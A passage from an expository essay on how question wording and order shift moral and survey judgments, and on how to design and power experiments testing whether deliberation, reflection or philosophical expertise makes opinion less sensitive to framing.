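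One of Demaree-Cotton's examples comes from an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996). A man selling a car lies to the buyer about a manufacturing defect, and the buyer is a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of the participants who read the stranger version first, 88% judged the lie to be worse when told to a friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. She concludes from this 22-point difference that a participant had a 78% chance of giving the same answer in the other order. The average across the significant effects in her survey of the literature was about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of a different answer. That is well below the 45% probability of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested is clearly too high for a belief to be justified.

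McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups does not show how many individuals would change. They are right, and the gap can be large. Suppose 60% of one group say yes to version A and 40% of another group say yes to version B. Perhaps 20% of people would switch from yes to no, and nobody would switch the other way. But perhaps 40% would switch from yes to no and 20% from no to yes, in which case 60% of people would change their answer and the shift would still be 20 points. In general, if the shares saying yes are p and q, the proportion of people who would answer differently is

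at least |p − q|, and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

With 60% and 40%, the share of people whose judgment changes with the frame could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. For the car seller, it could be from 22% to 46%. Demaree-Cotton's figure of 80% is the highest share of stable judgments that the data allow, and it is correct only if the frames never push anyone in the direction opposite to the average shift. That may often be nearly true, since it is hard to see why hearing about lives saved would make someone less likely to choose saving them for certain, but experiments that show each frame to a separate group can't confirm it.

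The two sides also rely on different evidence. Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem because participants say which programme they favour, which is not explicitly a moral judgment. Most of the results she used are order effects, which the meta-analysis did not cover. So we can infer little about the disease problem from her 80%, or about how the order of trolley cases affects judgments from the meta-analysis.

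Demaree-Cotton raises two complications. First, people outside the laboratory may meet several frames at once. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of changing a judgment, the chance that at least one would change it would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Nobody had tested whether frames combine like this. Second, a 20% average could mean that everybody's judgment depends on the frame a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people follow the frame every time.

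Much of this dispute doesn't matter for a collective output. A percentage or a majority vote depends on the net shift, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. A 20-point shift can flip a verdict whether 20% or 60% of individuals would have changed their answers. The individual figures matter when choosing what kind of refinement to try, because helping a few very suggestible people is a different task from helping everyone a little.

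### Giving the same people both versions

In a within-subject experiment, each participant answers both versions, usually with other questions in between, so researchers can count directly how many people switch in each direction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that experiments with separate groups cannot settle the reliability dispute on their own. They tested four types of moral framing effect on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Because this conclusion is limited to some judgments, it is compatible with Demaree-Cotton's view that many everyday judgments are more stable than answers to artificial dilemmas.

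McDonald and colleagues found an average d of 0.67 in within-subject experiments, where d is the average change in a person's answer divided by the standard deviation of the changes. That standard deviation is often smaller than the standard deviation of the answers, so a larger d in these experiments does not mean that the effect is larger when people see both versions. For example, if the correlation between people's two answers is 0.66, a within-subject d of 0.67 corresponds to about 0.55 on the scale used for separate groups.

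A drawback of within-subject experiments is that answering once can affect the next answer. People may remember what they said and try to be consistent. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) measured this with 1,313 participants, who rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. In the first round, 62% of the paired ratings differed. When participants rated the cases a second time, the total size of the differences fell by 23% among those who again saw the cases on separate screens, and by 38% among those who saw each pair together. Repeating the questions was enough to make people more consistent, so a second measurement may show a smaller framing effect even without any real refinement in between.

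The 62% figure is less damning than it sounds because it counts any difference between two answers, such as a 4 followed by a 5. Some people would have moved by a point even if they had been asked the same question twice.

A good compromise is to ask everyone the question with each framing but also analyse the first answers separately. The first answers give an uncontaminated comparison between groups, and the pairs of answers show who switched. If the two analyses give very different framing shifts, the first answer has probably influenced the second.

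### Order effects among the public

Order can matter as much as wording. The psychologists Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found both kinds of effect in trolley problems. People were more willing to divert a trolley from five workers towards one when the question described this as saving the five rather than killing the one. The order of the scenarios also changed some judgments, but according to Demaree-Cotton's summary, this happened only for certain cases that came after others with similar content.

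Later experiments found that judging one case first can change opinion of a second, with little effect in the other direction. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) asked about diverting the trolley (the Switch case) and about pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it (the Footbridge case). Diverting the trolley was acceptable to 94% of those who judged Switch first, but to only 78% of those who had just judged Footbridge. Order made almost no difference to opinion of Footbridge, which 46% found acceptable in one order and 48% in the other. People who have just condemned pushing the man may notice that diverting the trolley also kills somebody, whereas approving of the diversion does little to make the push seem better.

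Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, presented five trolley cases either from most to least agreeable or in the reverse order. The share of participants who said the agent should not divert the trolley in Switch was 32% when that case came first and 68% when it came last. The order flipped the majority, but each order had only 25 participants, so the 36-point shift has a margin of error of about 26 points. Opposition to pushing the man was 76% in one order and 80% in the other.

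The best-known survey example on a moral subject is Schuman and Presser's pair of questions about abortion. One asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion, and the other asked the same about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. About 61% said yes to the question about not wanting more children when it came first, but only 48% did when it came second, so the order determined whether a majority said yes. Support for abortion in the case of a defect was about 84% either way.

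*Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) recounts that Schuman and Presser distinguished two kinds of order effect. In a consistency effect, the answers to the two questions move closer together, as with the American and Communist reporters. In a contrast effect, they move further apart, as with abortion. The abortion result has at least two explanations. Not wanting another child may seem a weaker reason after respondents have thought about a serious defect. Or they may assume that the second question excludes the cases they have just considered, in which case they are answering a narrower question and their answers are not inconsistent.

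### The QQ equality

One regularity in order effects is surprisingly precise. In 2014, Wang, Solloway and colleagues, in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested a prediction known as the QQ (quantum question) equality. Their model borrows the mathematics of quantum theory, in which one measurement can change the result of the next, and treats answering a question as a measurement that changes the respondent's state of mind. For two yes-or-no questions A and B, it predicts that the share of people giving matching answers is the same in both orders:

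P(yes to A, then yes to B) + P(no to A, then no to B) = P(yes to B, then yes to A) + P(no to B, then no to A).

For example, a 1997 Gallup poll, which Wang and Busemeyer (2013) analysed, asked in random order whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Al Gore was. These are the results for people who answered yes or no to both questions.

| Judged honest | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
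|---|---|---|
| Both | 49% | 56% |
| Neither | 29% | 21% |
| Only Clinton | 4% | 3% |
| Only Gore | 18% | 20% |

Question order clearly changed the ratings. The share who trusted Clinton, whether or not they also trusted Gore, was 49 + 4 = 53% when his question came first and 56 + 3 = 59% when it came second. The share who trusted Gore was 56 + 20 = 76% when his question came first and 49 + 18 = 67% when it came second. But the share who gave the same answer about both men hardly changed. It was 49 + 29 = 78% with Clinton first and 56 + 21 = 77% with Gore first, because the increase in people who trusted both men nearly offset the decrease in people who trusted neither.

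Wang and colleagues found close agreement with the prediction in two laboratory experiments and in 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 respondents each. The prediction is impressive because it has no numbers that a researcher could adjust to fit the data.

It does not show that human judgment is quantum. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) gives a classical mechanism that produces order effects and always satisfies the equality. In a simple mechanism of this kind, 30% of respondents repeat their first answer and the rest answer both questions independently of the order. The repeaters always give matching answers, and the others match equally often in either order, so the equality holds. Clinton's rating would rise from 53% to about 60% when his question came second, and Gore's would fall from 76% to about 69%, which is close to what happened.

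The equality is most useful in a perturbation test as a check on the experiment. It should hold only if the two orders differ solely in which question people have already answered. The best-known exception is a pair of questions about the disgraced baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, in which the pollster also gave respondents background information. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) reports that researchers blamed this information for the failure, but argues that this explanation may be incomplete, since the information could count as part of each question. If the equality fails in a new study, that is a reason to check whether something other than the order changed. Even if it holds, the order may still have flipped the verdict, as it could have for Clinton had his ratings been a few points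 lower.

### The noise floor

People also change their answers when asked essentially the same question again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which killing one person would save others, then asked them again about a week later, with only the characters' names changed to make the scenarios harder to recognise. On a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other. Reversals ranged from 8% for a surgeon killing a patient for organs to 20% for diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one.

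*Fallible but improvable* reports 62% inconsistency between equivalent cases. If about half of all ratings change when people judge the same case twice, a large part of that apparent inconsistency could be ordinary noise. Subtracting one figure from the other would not show how much, because the two studies used different cases, scales and intervals.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found few signs that these changes came from reflection or discussion. Only 16% of participants said that they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and those people accounted for about a sixth of the changed ratings. In a third round, people who had already reversed a judgment were more likely than others to reverse it again, returning to their original position. That fits unsettled opinion better than lasting persuasion, although it doesn't show that most of those who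 changed went back.

People's choices between patients are also unstable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, repeating some pairs in ten sessions over two weeks. For each repeated pair, they measured how often participants gave their own most common answer. In the larger of two experiments, which analyzed 52 people, this averaged at least 99% for three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, but 86 to 88% for three controversial pairs. Based on the average and spread of these scores, two randomly chosen answers by the same person to a controversial pair would differ about a fifth of the time. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent.

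Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. On the controversial pairs, people spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice, and they were least stable when their other choices implied that the two patients had similar claims. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found much the same in a follow-up with 404 people, whose answers to repeated pairs departed from their usual choice about 6 to 20% of the time. Noise is likely to be worst on close moral questions, where framing is also most likely to change the verdict, so a researcher cannot use the noise level from an easier question as the baseline for a close one.

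### Separating noise from a framing shift

Random changes of answer largely cancel out in a group's percentage. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question twice and 14% of them reverse their answer. If each reversal is equally likely to go either way, the net number who switch in one direction has a standard deviation of √140, or about 12 people. So in 95% of cases, the group's percentage will change by less than about 2.4 points. A 9-point framing shift is therefore too large to dismiss as random reversals, even if 14% of individuals would change their answers without any change in framing.

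People may answer two versions of a question differently for reasons other than framing. To isolate the effect of framing, researchers can ask everyone twice, randomly assigning each person to get either the same version both times or two different versions. Because opinions can drift, the interval should be the same in both groups and as long as the refinement under study will take.

| Versions asked | Yes, then no | No, then yes | Total who switched | Net change in support |
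|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A again | 7% | 7% | 14% | 0 points |
| A, then B | 22% | 8% | 30% | −14 points |

The framing shift is the difference between the net changes, which is 14 points here. If support had also fallen by 4 points among people who answered version A twice, the framing shift would be 10 points, and the other 4 would be due to time or to answering twice. A full experiment would also include the sequences B then B and B then A, to check that the result does not depend on which version came first.

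Estimating how many individuals the wording affects takes a little more work. The obvious answer is 30 − 14 = 16%, but this is too low, because noise can also hide a real difference: a person with different settled answers to A and B may slip on one of them and appear consistent. If slips are independent and everyone makes them at the same rate, n is the share who switch on an identical question, and f is the share whose settled answers differ between the versions, then

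share who switch = f(1 − n) + (1 − f)n.

Solving for f gives (0.30 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.28), or about 22%. This is approximate because some people's answers are much noisier than others', but it is a better estimate than 16% or 30%.

In the same model, random slips pull every percentage towards 50%, which makes the framing shift look smaller. At the noise level in this example, a 14-point shift in the observed answers corresponds to a shift of about 16.5 points in people's settled views. This complicates tests of refinement. A confusing briefing that led people to answer more randomly would shrink the observed shift and make the verdict look more robust, while a good discussion that helped them settle their views could make the shift grow. Repeating some identical questions both before and after refinement would show whether people's answers had become more or less random.

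## Designing a fair comparison of refined and raw opinion

The simplest fair test of refinement needs four groups. Two groups answer a question straight away, one reading version A and the other version B. The other two also read one version each, but go through the refinement, such as a discussion, before answering it. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so on average the groups differ only in the version they read and in whether they went through the refinement. Druckman used a design of this kind to study group discussion.

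The table gives an invented set of results, as the percentage who say yes to a policy.

| | Version A | Version B | Framing shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw opinion | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| After refinement | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

The formula for the robustness gain ignores the direction of each shift:

robustness gain = |raw A − raw B| − |refined A − refined B|.

Here the gain is 20 − 10 = 10 points. A negative gain would mean that refinement had made opinion depend more on the wording. The gain ignores the direction of each shift because the direction can reverse. If version A drew 20 points more support before a discussion and version B drew 20 points more after it, the wording would matter as much as before, so the gain should be zero.

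People who turn up to discussions are unusual, which can bias the comparison. *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* (Gastil, 2018), a review, describes a study in which only 34% of those who had expressed some interest in taking part did so. People with more interest in politics and more trust in government were more likely to attend. Such people might react less to wording than ordinary poll respondents even without a discussion. Researchers can avoid this problem by first recruiting people who agree to attend, then randomly assigning them either to attend or to just answer the question. Those who miss the discussion they were assigned to should still answer the question and be counted in the discussion group, because the people who find the topic hardest may be the most likely to drop out.

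### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

The before-and-after surveys in a Deliberative Poll reveal how far opinion moved, but not how far it depends on the wording. In the example, support under version A fell from 60% to 55%. That fall is compatible with very different results under version B:

| Version B, before and after | Raw shift | Refined shift | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
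| 40%, then 45% | 20 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 40%, then 35% | 20 points | 20 points | 0 points |
| 40%, then 25% | 20 points | 30 points | −10 points |

Nobody who had seen only the results for version A could tell which of these had happened.

Using both versions before and after the event is better, but it still needs a control group, because people's answers change when they answer again. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two online forums run with Meta, on the metaverse and on generative AI. Randomly assigned control groups filled in both surveys without a briefing or discussion. In the first forum, the spread of opinion grew on 28 of 71 questions among the people who deliberated, but on only 2 in the control group, by less than 1% each time. Some convergence happens without a forum, and an organiser who looked only at the participants would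 have credited the forum with it.

### Why to report both the shift and the verdict

In the first example, refinement halves the framing shift, but the verdict still flips, with a majority for the policy under version A and against it under version B. On another issue, 80% might say yes to version A and 65% to version B. That 15-point shift is larger than the 10 points left in the first example, but a clear majority says yes to both versions.

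Refinement can even improve one measure while worsening the other, because it can move opinion towards or away from the threshold.

| Raw opinion, A and B | Refined opinion, A and B | Robustness gain | Raw verdict flips? | Refined verdict flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 55% and 45% | 10 points | Yes | Yes |
| 75% and 55% | 54% and 46% | 12 points | No | Yes |
| 52% and 48% | 62% and 54% | −4 points | Yes | No |

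In the second row, reporting only the gain would hide that the verdict now depends on the wording. In the third, reporting only the verdict would hide that opinion has become more sensitive to wording, which could matter on the next issue. The researcher should also state the threshold in advance. If the policy needs a two-thirds majority, 80% against 65% is a flip, because only the 80% meets the threshold.

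Opposite verdicts from two small panels are weak evidence of a framing effect. If 55% of a population would say yes after refinement, two randomly chosen panels of 101 people reading the same wording would still reach opposite verdicts about a quarter of the time.

### How many people the test needs

Researchers commonly plan for a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is no real gain, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is as large as expected. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026), these conventions treat a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect.

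The required number follows in three steps.

1. With n people in a group, the chance variation in a percentage has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Near an even split this is 0.25/n.
2. The gain combines four percentages, so their variances add up to 4 × 0.25/n = 1/n. The standard error of the gain is therefore 1/√n.
3. A result is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to pass that mark, the true gain must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total.

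A gain of 10 points must therefore equal 2.8/√n, which gives √n = 28 and n = 784. That is 784 people in each of the four groups, or 3,136 altogether. (The exact percentages in the example would reduce the figure to about 764.)

This is far more than it takes to detect the framing shift itself. By the same method, detecting a 20-point shift between raw answers to versions A and B would take about 98 people per version. The research-methods blog Data Colada gives the general rule that testing whether something eliminates an effect takes at least twice as many people per group as finding the effect, and about four times as many if the effect only falls by 70%. If the effect falls by half, the multiple is 2/0.5² = 8.

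Many experiments are much too small for this kind of question. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found that half had at most an 18% chance of detecting a typical difference between effects. So when a small study finds no significant robustness gain, we learn little about whether refinement works.

Small studies can also make refinement look better than it is. With 98 people in each group, a framing shift of 20 points in raw opinion would be statistically significant and a shift of 10 points in refined opinion would not. Those two results don't show that the discussion removed the framing effect. The shift is 10 points smaller after discussion, but the standard error of that reduction is about 10 points, so the data are also compatible with no reduction. The researcher has to test the difference between the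 two shifts directly.

Ignoring the direction of a shift creates the opposite problem, because positive and negative differences no longer cancel over repeated studies. Even if refinement completely eliminated the framing effect, two groups of 50 would differ by about 8 points on average by chance. When a small deliberative panel is compared with a large poll, the panel will therefore look more sensitive to wording than it is. Researchers can guard against this by also publishing each shift with its direction and margin of error.

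### Allowing for discussion groups

The figure of 784 assumes that each person's answer is independent of everyone else's. This is reasonable for people who answer alone, but members of a discussion group hear the same arguments and tend to form similar views. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if members of the same group are no more alike than people in different groups, and 1 if every group is unanimous.

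To see its effect, take a group of m people whose individual answers each have variance σ². The variance of their total is mσ² plus a contribution of ρσ² from each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the group's average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the sample must grow to make up for the similarity. For groups of five with a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. Each refined condition then needs 784 × 1.4, or about 1,098 people, which means 220 groups of five. The raw conditions still need 784 people each, because their participants don't talk to each other.

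Statisticians call this a partially nested design. Roberts, Batistatou and Roberts (2015), in *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design*, treat 0.05 and 0.1 as plausible correlations for therapy groups, though they cite 30 estimates from one type of group therapy that range from 0 to 0.26. In education, most correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. A discussion that ends in near-agreement could go well above that, and the cost rises quickly:

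| Intraclass correlation | People per refined condition, groups of 5 | People per refined condition, groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 941 | 1,215 |
| 0.1 | 1,098 | 1,646 |
| 0.2 | 1,411 | 2,509 |
| 0.5 | 2,352 | 5,096 |

Discussion places are also much more expensive than survey responses. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) shows how to divide participants to minimise either the total number or the budget. If a discussion place costs 25 times as much as a survey response, the standard formula for dividing a budget gives about 2,700 people in each raw condition and 640 in each refined one. This has nearly the same power as 784 raw and 1,098 refined but costs about a third less, because the extra, cheaper survey responses make up for some of the precision lost by having fewer people in discussions.

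If each wording is tested at only one event, no formula can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the event. If everyone who reads version A hears one panel of experts and everyone who reads version B hears another, the influence of a persuasive speaker could be mistaken for a framing effect. Discussion leaders pose the same risk. Gastil describes a field experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe in which more than 3,500 citizens discussed national policy in groups with randomly assigned leaders. The groups' conclusions correlated strongly with their leaders' own positions. Each leader should therefore run groups under both versions, and the organisers should either give all groups the same expert session or hold many separate sessions.

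### Where the versions can differ

Question wording can influence a deliberative process at several stages. In the basic design, each participant reads the same version at the start and at the vote, so the experiment tests the process as a whole. To find out which stage is vulnerable, a researcher has to vary the wording at one stage and keep it fixed at the others.

| Stage that varies | What stays the same | Suitable comparison |
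|---|---|---|
| Opening question | Briefing material and final ballot | People who read the opening question and vote at once |
| Briefing material | Opening question and final ballot | People who read the briefing and vote without discussion |
| Final ballot | Opening question and briefing material | People who see only the ballot |
| Summary | The opinions to be summarised | A count of the same people's votes |

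Refinement can correct only what comes before it, so a good result at one stage doesn't carry over to later ones. In the disease problem, for example, a discussion may remove the effect of the opening question. But if the ballot then uses a new phrase such as "abandon 400 people", participants see it too late to discuss it. Even if both ballot versions produce the same vote, whoever writes the summary can introduce another frame.

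Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Two versions at each of the four stages make 16 combinations, and Gastil cites an estimate that a full experimental test of a well-known theory of groupthink would need 7,680 participants. A more practical approach is to toss a coin for each group at each stage to decide which version it gets. The researcher can then use all the groups to estimate the average effect of each stage, but will learn little about how the stages interact.

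### Controls against false stability

Random answering could account for the whole robustness gain in the first example. If a confusing briefing led half the participants to answer at random, the 60% for version A would become 55% (half of 60% plus half of 50%), and the 40% for version B would become 45%.

A version with a morally relevant change can expose this. In the disease problem, the researcher might raise the number of people the sure option saves from 200 to 300 and leave the gamble unchanged. People who chose the sure option then have even more reason to choose it, and some who chose the gamble should switch. If this change moves raw opinion by 30 points, the two explanations of the gain predict different results.

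| | Effect of rewording | Effect of saving 100 more people |
|---|---|---|
| Raw opinion | 20 points | 30 points |
| Refined, if people resist the wording | 10 points | About 30 points |
| Refined, if half answer at random | 10 points | 15 points |

The researcher should choose a change that matters on any reasonable moral view and predict its direction in advance. Otherwise, someone could explain away a weak response by saying that participants had decided the change was irrelevant.

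People's tendency to stay consistent with an earlier answer can also distort the comparison. If they answer version A before a discussion and version B after it, those who repeat their answer will seem unaffected by the wording. If they answer version A both times, repeating their answer preserves the wording's original effect and can hide a real gain. Researchers can address this by giving the first survey to only a random half of the participants. If the two halves' final answers differ, the first survey has influenced the result. The organisers of the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, whose panels assess ballot measures, don't ask for opinions beforehand because they worry about this kind of bias.

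Stating an opinion aloud may make people less likely to change it. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, randomly assigned 122 students in Geneva to three styles of discussion about political rights for foreigners. Opinions changed least when the moderator asked everyone to state and justify a position at the start, and most when the moderator asked them only to introduce themselves.

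Goyal and colleagues offer another way to tell whether people repeat their answers or revise them. They compare every pair of respondents and check whether the one who was more in favour before the event is still more in favour afterwards. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. τ is 1 if everyone repeats their answer or everyone moves the same distance. In the first forum, the median τ was 0.25 for participants and 0.30 for the control group, and τ was lower for participants on 69 of the 71 questions.

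Goyal and colleagues suggest that this reordering may reflect real engagement with the arguments. The difference is consistent but small. A τ of 0.25 means that about 38% of pairs reversed their order, compared with 35% in the control group, which did not deliberate. A low τ rules out simple repetition, but it doesn't show that anyone reasoned well, because random answering would also reorder people.

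Conformity is harder to handle because its effect depends on who is in the group. Suppose everyone in a group of five adopts the initial majority's view. If all five have read the same version, the 60% and 40% in the example become about 68% and 32%, and the framing shift grows from 20 points to more than 36. But if a coin toss decides which version each member reads, version A readers end up at about 54% and version B readers at about 46%. The shift shrinks to 7.5 points, a robustness gain of 12.5 points, even though no one has considered any arguments.

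Private voting reduces the pressure to conform, and random assignment to groups makes it possible to measure the influence that remains. The researcher checks whether people's final answers depend on the initial views of others in their group, after allowing for their own. In the Geneva experiment, this influence was greatest in the groups that began with introductions only. Those groups also changed their opinions most, but they showed no gain in knowledge and the quality of their discussion was poor. J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, which covers 3,128 Americans in 330 randomly composed groups, reports that discussion did not necessarily make people conform.

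Influence from other members could also be legitimate persuasion. In a third forum, involving American colleges, Goyal and colleagues found that people's opinions moved towards the side with more support in their group's discussion, even if they had said nothing on the topic. The relationship was stronger when speakers backed their points with examples or anecdotes, which is more like persuasion than pure conformity. But this forum had no control group, and participants may have formed their new opinions from the briefing, before they spoke.

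A group's written statement may be stable because it is vague. Almost any group could produce "AI systems should respect people's values" under almost any wording. To check for this, researchers can give the statements and ten concrete cases to readers who don't know which version each group saw, and ask what each statement recommends in each case. If readers can apply a statement to only two of the cases, agreement between versions on those two means little. Researchers should report the number of cases each statement settles alongside the measure of its stability.

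It also helps to hold a secret ballot before the group drafts anything. Gastil describes a Finnish experiment on energy policy in which half of the 12 groups voted secretly and the other half had to write a joint statement. The groups that wrote statements gained more knowledge, so a statement may be worth asking for. But a ballot beforehand would show whether the members had agreed on a policy or only on the wording.

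### Raw opinion with rotated wordings

A pollster can make a verdict less dependent on wording without refining anybody's opinion, by randomly assigning each respondent one of several equivalent wordings and averaging the results. In the first example, the raw average is 50%, and another poll that rotated the same two versions would again get about 50%. Refinement under a single version gave 55% or 45%, depending on which version the organisers chose, so its verdict depended much more on wording than the rotated poll's did.

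A raw poll averaged over several wordings has an unfair advantage if the test uses those same wordings. A fairer comparison would draw new wordings at random for each poll or discussion from a large pool of equivalent ones. Suppose the results of single-wording raw polls have a standard deviation of 10 points across the pool. The average over k randomly chosen wordings then has a standard deviation of about 10/√k, which is 5 points for four wordings. Refinement that halves the effect of every wording also reduces the standard deviation to 5 points, so an expensive discussion that achieves this is about as stable as a poll that rotates four wordings.

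Organisers can combine the two methods by giving different discussion groups different wordings. In this example, that would reduce the standard deviation to 2.5 points. A fair comparison would therefore use the same number of wordings for raw and refined opinion, or give both methods the same budget.

Rotation still has a serious weakness because it averages people's mistakes without correcting them and cannot remove a bias that all the wordings share. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with two choices about money, for example, everyone picked the better combination once it was spelled out, but no average of the answers to the separate choices would have revealed this. If refinement helps people notice something they had missed, its verdict may differ from the rotated average and be better as a result. Researchers can look for evidence of this in the reasons people give.

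Reading is another inexpensive alternative to discussion. Gastil describes a randomised trial in which 961 Americans discussed the use of medical evidence in 76 groups and another 377 only read the background materials. The share of factual questions that people answered correctly rose by 8% among the readers and by 17% in the most intensive discussions, which lasted three days. Gastil considers the differences between the methods slight and asks whether the discussions were worth their cost. The trial compared knowledge and attitudes, so it doesn't show whether reading reduces framing effects as well as discussion does. The basic design could add two groups, one for each version, that read the briefing but don't discuss it. Comparing them with the groups that do would show how much of the robustness gain comes from discussion.

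## Testing individual reflection and expertise

The easiest kinds of refinement to arrange involve one person at a time. An organiser can ask people to think harder before they answer, or put the question to people who study such questions professionally. Neither requires a meeting, so researchers can test both on fairly large samples.

Professional philosophers are a natural group to study because many of them have known the standard dilemmas for years, and they do unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers. If training and careful thought protect anyone from the effects of wording and order, they should protect philosophers judging familiar cases.

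### The experiments on philosophers

The first experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman included two trolley cases: Switch, in which a bystander diverts the vehicle onto a sidetrack where it kills one person, and Push, a version of Footbridge. Participants rated how good or bad each action was. As in other trolley experiments, the order of the cases mainly affected how participants rated Switch, so they were more likely to give both cases the same rating if they had read Push first.

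| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 points |

Philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics did no better, at 50% and 75%.

The second experiment, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to resist framing and order effects. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman randomly assigned half of all participants to a reflection condition. The instructions asked this half to consider arguments on both sides and how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case". They also had to wait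 at least 15 seconds after reading each scenario before they could answer. The other half received no special instructions.

Every participant judged Switch and either Push or a new case called Drop, in which pulling a lever drops a person into the vehicle's path. They then chose between a sure option and a gamble in two scenarios modelled on the disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown. One scenario described the outcomes as people saved and the other as deaths, in random order. These are the results for the scenario each participant saw first.

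| Group | Chose the gamble, "die" version | Chose the gamble, "saved" version | Framing shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

Changing the wording reversed the majority in both groups. By the usual formula, the robustness gain from asking philosophers instead of other academics is 40 − 47 = −7 points, but this difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

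The order of the trolley cases also changed respondents' ratings, by about as much for philosophers as for everyone else. Across all respondents, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, 46% gave the same rating when Switch came first, and 70% did when Drop came first. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), Switch's average rating was 3.2 when it came first, on the good side of the midpoint, and 4.2 when it came second, on the bad side.

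Reflection roughly doubled the time people took. The median response time rose from 49 to 98 seconds for the first trolley case, and from 45 to 77 seconds for the first disaster scenario. Reflection also made people more likely to rate their two trolley cases differently. Only 39% of people in the reflection condition gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that reflection reduced either the order effect or the framing effect.

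### An order effect in place of a framing effect

In the second disaster scenario, participants' choices moved towards what people had chosen under the opposite wording. The regression estimates in the 2015 study imply that around 55% of philosophers took the gamble in their second scenario, whichever wording it used. An organiser who looked only at those answers would think the framing effect had nearly disappeared.

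But the first version still influenced the results. Philosophers who began with the "die" version chose the gamble about 79% of the time and then about 55% of the time, an average of 67%. Those who began with the "saved" version chose it about 32% and then 55% of the time, an average of about 44%. Much of the framing effect had turned into an order effect. (This pattern also counts against Mandel's "at least" reading as a full explanation, since the wording of each version was the same in both positions.)

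### How much the null results rule out

Schwitzgebel and Cushman measured framing effects with odds ratios. Among philosophers, the odds of choosing the gamble (the share who chose it divided by the share who didn't) were 7.9 times as high under one version as under the other. Among other academics, they were 6.4 times as high.

They report a 95% chance of detecting an interaction with an odds ratio of 1.23. This difference is larger than it looks because they coded each variable as +1 or −1, so the corresponding ratio between two groups' framing effects is 1.23⁴, or about 2.3. That is roughly the difference between a shift of 40 percentage points and one of 22.

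The philosophers' framing shift was 7 points larger than the other academics', with a margin of error of about 10 points, so training in philosophy probably reduces the shift by no more than 3 points. A modest benefit from reflection is harder to rule out. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a halving of the framing shift, but it had only about an even chance of detecting a 10-point reduction.

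The evidence about the most specialised philosophers is weaker. About 13% of the philosophers, or around 65 people, claimed expertise on framing effects, which left about 32 for each version. With so few people, only an advantage of more than 30 points would have been likely to show up. On the trolley cases, philosophy professors who specialised in ethics had a larger order effect than the other philosophers (30 points against 10). This difference was not quite statistically significant and was one of many comparisons, so it would be unwise to conclude that ethicists are more susceptible to order effects.

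The experiment also compared philosophers with other highly educated people, so it does not show whether academics in general are less affected by wording than the public. The 2015 study cites two discouraging findings. In one experiment, intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects than college students, and in a meta-analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference.

### A result that did not replicate

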